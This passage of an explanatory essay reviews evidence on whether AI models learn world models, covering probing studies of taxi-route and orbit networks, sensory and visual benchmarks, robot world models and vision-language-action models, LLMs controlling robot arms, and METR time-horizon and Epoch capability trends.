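Making legal moves in a game is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no knowledge of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because a column is almost never full.

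"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same place, a model that tracks location correctly should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, it should allow some continuations after only one of them. The researchers tested networks trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The networks produced a legal turn nearly every time, and those trained on efficient routes usually found the shortest route. But they did badly on the stricter test. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also did much worse when forced to take detours.

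Critics of LLMs have often relied on this result, and Transformer cited it in July 2026 as a reason to call the evidence on world models mixed. Two months later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map.

Their probes could identify 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. To check that the network used this information, they edited its activity to move the taxi next to its destination, and for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, it made the correct final turn at least once. They also put the code for an intersection into the network and added a move. The intersection code that grew most belonged to the correct neighbour for 77 percent of streets, and the correct neighbour was among the top five for 93 percent. They also found an internal compass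 that points towards the destination. Turning it changed the taxi's direction, and after they removed it, the taxi kept making legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The network made these errors because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their codes overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the code for another one can become stronger, and the network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happens mostly late in a long trip when the destination is still far away, which almost never occurred in training. Training trips began about nine moves from the destination, while the trips in the test that produced the strange map were typically 32 moves from start to destination. Even in that test, the network made an illegal move on only 8.5 percent of trips. Strengthening the correct signal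 or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely.

Beckmann and colleagues also looked at 146 pairs of routes from the stricter test. The network represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs on which it failed.

So it was wrong to infer from this network's bad directions that it had a bad map. The practical finding still holds, because the network made an illegal move on a quarter of trips when the researchers kept forcing it off course. For forecasting, though, it matters whether LLMs have no map or get lost on long trips, because the first fault may need a different kind of training, while the second may only need practice on longer trips. Nobody has yet analyzed a full-size LLM in this much detail, so it is unclear how many of its mistakes are of the second kind.

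### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why with gravity, which also accounts for falling objects and much else. Either description predicts a planet's path very well, so a network could predict orbits accurately without having learned about gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network would learn Newton's law of gravity.

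They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a sample of correct gravitational forces and had it predict others. If it had already learned something like Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough. Newton's law for the force between a planet and the sun is:

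$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different one for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simpler program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law.

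Part of this test was nearly impossible because the force depends on the planet's mass, m₁, and the training data contained very little information about it. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. This explains only part of the network's failure, because it could still have learned how the force changes with distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. An untrained network has no information about which intervals are neighbours, so it has to learn which positions are close together. Liu's team found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, which made it very hard to work out accurate distances, and therefore forces.

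They gave a new network ordinary numbers in place of tokens, and added noise during training so it would learn to recover from small errors. They also used simpler data, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. Then they varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed it for gravitational force and the dimensions of the elliptical orbit.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
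|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network was given only two of a planet's positions, it calculated the force on the planet, as Newton would have, but when given 100 it fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. The version that fitted an ellipse made more accurate predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. Training for accuracy therefore did not favor the deeper law, which describes the force.

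This supports part of the case against scaling. More data and a larger network won't necessarily produce a deeper explanation if a shallower one predicts the training data just as well. Liu's team also chose the limit of two positions to suit the law they wanted, which a scientist facing an unknown law couldn't do. But these experiments test whether networks can *discover* physics from raw observations, whereas an LLM's training data includes Newton's law in thousands of textbooks, with worked examples. A small network's failure to rediscover gravity therefore isn't evidence that LLMs haven't learned about it.

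Vafa and colleagues found similar shortcuts in Othello. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, then trained them further on new questions about the board, such as which player had more discs. The networks often treated different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When one network reconstructed the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This makes the Othello result less impressive than Li's probes suggest, since a network's internal board may be good enough for its task but unreliable for anything else. The taxi network also groups intersections that allow the same turns, yet its map is accurate. The grouping is useful there because the network will still make a legal turn if it confuses two such intersections.

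### Words for the senses

Artificial games can't show whether text teaches a model about smells, textures or movements. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They had several LLMs rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Some ratings had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a thing through smell, or about movement, such as how much it involves the hands or feet.

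The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that had little to do with the body, less close on the senses, and least close on movement. We would expect this order if the grounding arguments are right. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on features related to vision. These models differed from the text-only ones in other ways too, but there is no obvious reason a general improvement would have favoured vision, so the images probably helped.

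Ratings are an indirect measure, however, because a model could misjudge how much a word involves the feet and still give sound advice about football. The LLMs in the study are also now several generations old. Text does carry some sensory structure. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of BERT, a 2018 language model, which found that its internal activity for colour words had a geometry related to a standard three-dimensional model of colour.

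Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a much stronger claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that as models improve, their internal representations converge, whatever kind of data they train on, because all the data comes from one world. To test this, they ran pictures through vision models and matching captions through language models, then measured whether items that were close neighbours in one model were also neighbours in the other. Better language models agreed more with vision models. If this continued, a language model would end up with much the same representation of the world as a system that can see. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers weren't sure whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

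*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common scores for measuring convergence can rise simply because networks get larger, even when the networks have nothing in common. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with the one the same networks produced on shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Text and vision models still matched to some extent in which things they represented as neighbours, but not in how far apart those things were. A language model may represent a cup as more like a bowl than a bicycle, as a vision model does, without having the same representation of cups.

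### Looking at pictures

Training on images should supply some of what text leaves out, but LLMs still fail at visual tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), published in July, contains 85 problems of 17 kinds that require looking around an image, for example to count the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent. Newer models may do far better, as they did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But in November, *HumanSightBench* (2026) still reported consistent visual weaknesses across 2,876 questions that ordinary people can answer reliably.

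On 24 November 2026, Google researchers released a wider test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model looks at a photograph and counts the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, so the researchers could tell whether a model solves a kind of problem every time or only sometimes.

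The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they solved at least one question in every group. But when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the five models' scores fell to an average of 86 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Some weaker models fell much further, and the lowest score among the 12 models in the paper's main comparison was 18.6 percent.

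Much of the drop from 97 to 86 percent comes from small errors adding up, rather than from a separate weakness that the single-try score had hidden. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only 89 percent of the time.

The exam also overrepresents easy questions that models have got wrong. Kelly's team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. Even so, the best models now score above 95 percent on the exam. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the six months before the release, and the company is asking the public for new questions that models still get wrong.

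Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23 percent. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58 percent, so a model was about twice as likely to fail on a question with an image as on one without. More reasoning time helped much less with these mistakes than with mistakes on text. That makes sense if the error occurs when the model takes in the image, because further reasoning can't recover an object the model failed to register.

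These results give some support to LeCun's argument that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text loses too much. They don't show that a model has to act in the world to see properly. Counting mugs in a photograph doesn't require knowing how heavy they are, and better image training might fix the counting errors. The exam barely tests physical understanding, because only 16 of its 544 questions cover common sense and basic physics, such as gravity or the fact that hidden objects still exist.

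## Results from robots and learned world models

If the physical world supplies something that text lacks, models trained on video or robot data should do things that language models can't, and should keep improving as developers collect more of that data. Both have happened to some extent since 2025. But in September 2026, a language model with no robot fine-tuning beat 40 specialised robot models on a test of handling objects, which makes it harder to say where physical skill comes from.

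### Predicting a summary of the scene

LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied it to video and then to robots in a Meta project that included LeCun. Training works as follows:

1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides some of them.
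2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, known as a representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives this representation and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the representation of each hidden block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the right answers.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to those answers.

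The quantity to reduce is

$$\left\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|_1$$

where x is the clip with blocks hidden, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its slow copy, P is the predictor, and Δ marks the hidden positions. The double bars add up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

Because the right answers are learned, the encoder can leave out whatever nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and keep things like the path of a moving ball. But it could also give every scene the same numbers, which would make the predictions always correct but useless. To prevent this, the training algorithm updates the copy's weights as a running average of the encoder's instead of adjusting them directly.

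Meta's team trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. This taught the model how scenes change, but not how a robot's movements change them. So the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with a record of the arm's movements. To direct the arm, the team gives the system a photograph of the desired result. The system samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and narrows them down over ten rounds to the one whose predicted result is closest to the photograph. The arm makes that movement, and the process repeats.

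The team tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that had learned to imitate the actions in over a million robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
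| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is a good result for 62 hours of robot data. A comparison with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, also supports LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. Using the same planning method, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

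The tasks were simple, though, and people helped the system. For picking and placing, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the end. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. As plans get longer, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Each figure is also based on only twenty attempts, so chance may explain why the arm did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one.

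The amount of video V-JEPA 2 was trained on is a problem for LeCun's argument about the four-year-old. The model saw a million hours, more than 60 times the 16,000 hours that such a child has been awake, and still grasped a box only one time in four. A child's experience differs in kind, since it is continuous and the child acts throughout. But if that difference explains the gap, the missing ingredient is acting or a better way of learning, and comparing how many bytes each has seen does not help identify it.

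### Worlds made of pixels

Other developers build world models that do generate pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a photorealistic scene that a person or a software agent can move around in. According to Transformer, as of July 2026 a scene lasted only a few minutes, and an agent could do little besides walk and jump. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, has said that its own video generator and Genie 3 both show "what a viewer would see, not what is." A generated city may look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone drives through it. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey makes similar models, compared the current generation to GPT-2.

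This fault matters less for a film than for a robot, which must predict whether a shelf will hold. Despite the failure of Cosmos in 2025, predicting images can work for robots, though LeCun may be right that it wastes effort. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, predicts future camera images and the robot's next actions together. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that a faster version takes about 124 milliseconds to predict an action. With a reasoning model planning the steps, GR00T 2 assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding 97 or 98 times out of 100 with each.

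### Adding actions to a language model

Most robot models since 2023 have started from a language model. In 2022, Google's SayCan used one to divide a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and separate software moved the robot. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google researchers built RT-2 in 2023 by further training a language model that could process images on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 could turn a camera image and an instruction into numbers giving the position and rotation of the gripper. Such a system is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

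The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and could issue only one to three commands a second, too few for many tasks. Later vision-language-action models (VLAs) are much smaller. π0, the first from the start-up Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to plan one second of movement. Even the largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for leading LLMs reach into the trillions. VLAs therefore trade most of a large language model's general knowledge for speed, and they tend to perform poorly in new settings and on long plans.

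### What more physical data buys

The best evidence on scaling comes from Generalist, a start-up that collects recordings of people and robots handling objects. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of such recordings. The company trained copies on different amounts of data, gave them all the same further training on particular jobs, and measured how far their predicted movements were from the recorded ones. The error L followed a power law in the amount of data D:

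$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

D_c and α are constants fitted separately for each set of tasks. Kaplan and McCandlish's team used the same form for text in 2020. Under this formula, error approaches zero as data grows, which can't be right in the long run because two people will fold the same shirt differently. As with text, a lower error does not guarantee a useful skill, but Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots and found that more pretraining data led to more successes.

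Models with a billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Researchers had seen text models stall this way at around 10 million parameters. If physical skill does need larger networks, that conflicts with a robot's need to respond quickly.

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which it had pretrained on over 500,000 hours of recordings from devices worn by people, with no robot data. Each task then required about an hour of robot data. The table compares GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a network that had no pretraining.

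| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The middle column is the clearer evidence that physical data helps. GEN-1 also had better algorithms and practised by trial and error, so its further improvement has several causes. Generalist chose these repetitive jobs and acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent.

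New tasks are harder for robots. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (Generalist, August 2026) reports results on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the model's context and no further training, the robot succeeded 59 percent of the time on average. After ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations, success rose to 83 percent. A model that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush could also sweep it in with a banana, and when it had a dustpan, it scooped the block up instead. The company found no examples in the training data of a dustpan being used that way.

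NVIDIA found a similar pattern with GR00T 2. The company trained it on 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers, and 23,500 hours of people operating robots remotely. As the amount of human video increased, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent. 易 reports that on 50 tasks new to the robot, it succeeded 40 percent of the time with no examples and 95 percent after five demonstrations of each task. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models became able to learn robot tasks from human video as the models grew.

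So skill does seem to grow with physical data roughly as language ability grew with text, at least on the companies' own measures, but physical data is much scarcer. GEN-1's half a million hours amount to 57 years of continuous recording, whereas a person would need over 400,000 years to read a large model's training text. Generalist was adding just over 10,000 hours a week in late 2025. At that rate, it would need more than nine years to collect ten times as much data as GEN-1 had. The company says collection is accelerating, and ordinary video could fill some of the gap.

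It is harder to tell how much of the skill comes from the underlying language model. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that people in the field had worried for years that nearly all of it did, and that physical data added only "this very thin layer". He thinks GEN-1.5 has ended that worry. Yet the same article describes his company's method as a combination of LLM training and physical data, while Generalist says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical data. Without a clear account of how much language training was used, outsiders can't tell how much each source contributed.

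### A language model at the controls

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested another way to divide the work. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general LLM, direct control of two simulated robot arms without any robot fine-tuning. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the position of the arms, and it replied with where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software calculated the joint movements. Astra made 50 attempts at each of the 42 tasks in the RoboDojo test.

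Astra succeeded 22.5 percent of the time, more than any of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, reached 19.3 percent. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which had learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement, reached 13.9 percent. Astra's lead hides two very different records:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
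| Generalising to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40 percent of attempts, while no robot model succeeded in twenty attempts. But Astra built a tower in only 2 percent of attempts, compared with 79 percent for the best robot model, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. This suggests that understanding of what to do comes from the large language model and control over how to do it comes from physical data. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang's team gave written task descriptions to the LLMs but not to the robot models.

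*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra did far better when it could study each benchmark's training demonstrations, write itself notes and helper programs, and make up to ten times the usual number of movements. Its success rate on RoboDojo rose to 81.9 percent, mostly because the extra movements let it notice a failed grasp and try again. This strategy often failed on real robots. A simulated arm can hit a table repeatedly without harm, but a real arm can damage itself or break a glass by dropping it.

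Speed and cost are the other obstacles. In NVIDIA's tests on a different simulated benchmark, Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time when it worked as a coding agent, while the best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51 percent. Each success cost about $36, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). When Astra controlled the robot directly, the cost fell to about $2, but the success rate also fell, to 66.3 percent, and each decision took almost 19 seconds. A warehouse worker paid $20 an hour who needed 30 seconds for the same job would cost about 17 cents.

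Better software can reduce these costs without a new model. The independent tester Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With tools that let Astra send several commands at once, its success rate rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of GPT-6 as a robot operator, cites an earlier finding that the performance of Claude models depends strongly on how developers connect them to the robot.

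Newer models are also better, though still clumsy. On 25 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis published results for nine LLMs that wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate program kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, and September's GPT-6 Astra scored 46. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that all nine could steer the robot around a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and they put five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, so LeCun's complaint about the dishwasher still holds. They moved boxes only by pressing them between the robot's palms, never by closing its fingers.

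### Driving

Machines have had more practice at driving than at any other physical skill. Transformer notes that, after more than 200 million miles on real roads, Waymo's cars can still drive in circles for no clear reason.

Waymo's extensive driving experience has produced skill at driving and no sign of broader ability. This counts against the idea that contact with the physical world turns a narrow system into a general one, but it isn't decisive, because Waymo built its software only to drive. An advocate of physical training would want to see the same experience used to train a model that also learns from language and many other activities.

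Language models have meanwhile begun, in a small way, to control physical machines. In July 2026, Transformer wrote that LLMs cannot drive a car. By September, people were sharing a video of Astra driving one in a parking lot. Astra is still far from ready for roads, because a car going 25 miles an hour would travel about 200 metres during one of the 19-second decisions in NVIDIA's test.

### Bets on other routes

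Investors have put over a billion dollars into each of two companies that want to replace the LLM approach, and about the same amount into a third that builds models of physical space.

| Company | Approach | Money raised in 2026 | Shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models based on JEPA | $1.03 billion, March | No product; still in a research phase in September |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | RL from experience, without human data | Over $1 billion, April | No product as of July |
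| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Models of three-dimensional scenes | $1 billion | Marble, a scene-building product, and the Atlas model |

AMI raised its money at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and would not release a product within months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI had no research results of its own yet. In December 2025, LeCun and some of his future colleagues had published VL-JEPA, a model for understanding images that matched slightly larger rivals while doing about a third of the work to produce its answers. In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads AMI's world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to a TechCrunch report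 cited in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a model that works with text, images, video and 3D shapes. It can reconstruct a real place from a few photographs and produce up to a minute of video from any camera path, and the company says it improves with more training computation. This is progress in modelling how places look and where things are in them, but World Labs has not yet shown that such a model helps a machine reason.

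OpenAI has taken the opposite approach. At the start of 2026, its robotics researchers thought video models such as Sora would be the best basis for robots. They then found that Astra and other general models could control robots directly, and by November the company had dissolved the robotics team and moved its members into general research and applications. Cost-cutting may have been one reason, since OpenAI had just reported a large quarterly loss, but unwire.hk quotes the company as calling the move a commitment to robotics. OpenAI hopes to show a humanoid in 2027.

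### From robots to researchers and back

Poor performance in robotics is weak evidence that language models can't do research. OpenAI's models settled open problems in mathematics in the same months that they failed to load a washing machine, so whatever they lacked for the physical task did not prevent them from doing mathematics. Laboratory science is different because someone has to carry out the experiments, but robots are beginning to learn parts of that work. GR00T 2 learned from human demonstrations alone to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, and succeeded 65 percent of the time.

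Some of Astra's failures with robots are relevant to research. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that it often could not tell whether it had finished a task or why an attempt had failed, and that it lost track of its progress over long jobs. In one setting it left a refrigerator open because it was concentrating on the next step. These problems don't come from poor grip, and they could also arise in research. A coding agent gets around them with tests and error messages, but a researcher pursuing a vague question has no such help. Robot tests may therefore give some indication of how models would handle research without clear feedback, though nobody has checked whether performance on the two is correlated.

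The opposite inference, that physical skill will follow from strength in text, also has a mixed record. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 0.9 percent of attempts at RoboDojo with the same controls that Astra used, so being a capable language model was not enough. Astra's improvement came in a release that OpenAI promoted for operating computers and building 3D models. Training on those tasks may have taught it spatial reasoning, which would be closer to learning by practice than by reading. OpenAI has not explained the improvement, so outsiders can't tell.

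Robots' poor precision, low speed and high cost will probably delay high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than superintelligence. How much more depends partly on whether AI can design small, fast robot models that learn from little data. If it can't, training robots will still require many hours of recordings of people doing physical tasks such as folding laundry.

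## Measured trends in what language models can do

Language models have improved much more steadily at software and mathematics than at handling objects, so most attempts to extrapolate AI progress start from computer work. The best-known measure is the time horizon from the evaluator METR. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and people who share the graph online often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. METR measures something narrower than the ability to replace office workers.

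### Ability in human hours

A benchmark score depends on which questions the designers chose. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used the time a person needs to complete a task as a common measure of difficulty. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

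METR's team had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, make more than 800 attempts at these tasks, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded. (The average is a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow person from distorting it.) Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

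$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. For OpenAI's o3 it was 110 minutes. The horizon at 80 percent success is four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, the curve for o3 looks like this:

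| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes |
| 50% | 110 minutes |
| 20% | about 9 hours |

METR had too few tasks to trust the curve at a 95 percent success rate, though an employer would often want at least that. The 110 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long o3 runs. A model may finish a two-hour task in five minutes or fail a two-minute one.

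### From seven months to under four

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. METR's paper, first published in March 2025 and later revised to include o3, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since then (207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240). Progress looked faster at the end of the period. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was clearly above the long-run trend.

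Later models have stayed above it. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein discussed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026). In March 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR revised the graph again on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

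That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold on the original trend. A rough check gives a similar rate. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours at 50 percent success, it is 22 times o3's. The two models came out 17 months apart, so the horizon would have doubled every 3.8 months. The seven-month trend would have reached only about ten hours by Astra's release.

Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if a model can do a task half the time, its successors can do it 80 percent of the time about two doublings later. Two doublings took 14 months in 2025 and take about seven at the present rate.

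### Where the measure loses precision

The interval around Mythos Preview's 16-hour estimate ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the recent pace of progress, the lower limit is about three months behind the estimate and the upper limit about six months ahead of it.

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the original collection had few that took more than eight hours. Once a model solves most of those, the estimate depends on a handful of failures. More long tasks would help, but five people attempting a 40-hour task would use 200 hours, and some of them would fail. The November update therefore includes tasks whose length METR has estimated rather than timed. Its full title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities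 are improving rapidly*).

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon, since a batch of unusually easy tasks will raise every model's result and so affect the growth rate less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47 percent. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

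### Whose hours, and on what work

People who already know a project work much faster than newcomers. When Kwa's team tested real tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to Mythos Preview, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to roughly one to three hours of work by someone who knows the code.

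The benchmark tasks also come with complete instructions, and a program marks the results. Kwa's team rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. This gives some support for extrapolating the trend, but not much, because a program could mark even the messiest of these tasks.

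A model's time horizon depends on the kind of work, and the well-known figure applies to only one group of tasks. METR (2026) said in a January note on the limits of its method that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

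### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI has another way to keep measuring after models outgrow a test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks by estimating how able each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index that it built from mathematics questions:

$$P = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

P is the chance that model i answers question j correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI uses much the same formula, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two.

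Two invented tests show how this works. Both have a = 0.1.

| Model's ability | Score on old test (difficulty 120) | Score on new test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The old test shows almost no progress from the second model to the third, but the new test still separates them. Because some models have been scored on both tests, the index can join the results into one line.

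*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in 15 months. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon, so 24 points would be nearly five doublings, or about one every three months. The two measures agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since both depend heavily on coding and other work with right answers.

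### Testing for acceleration

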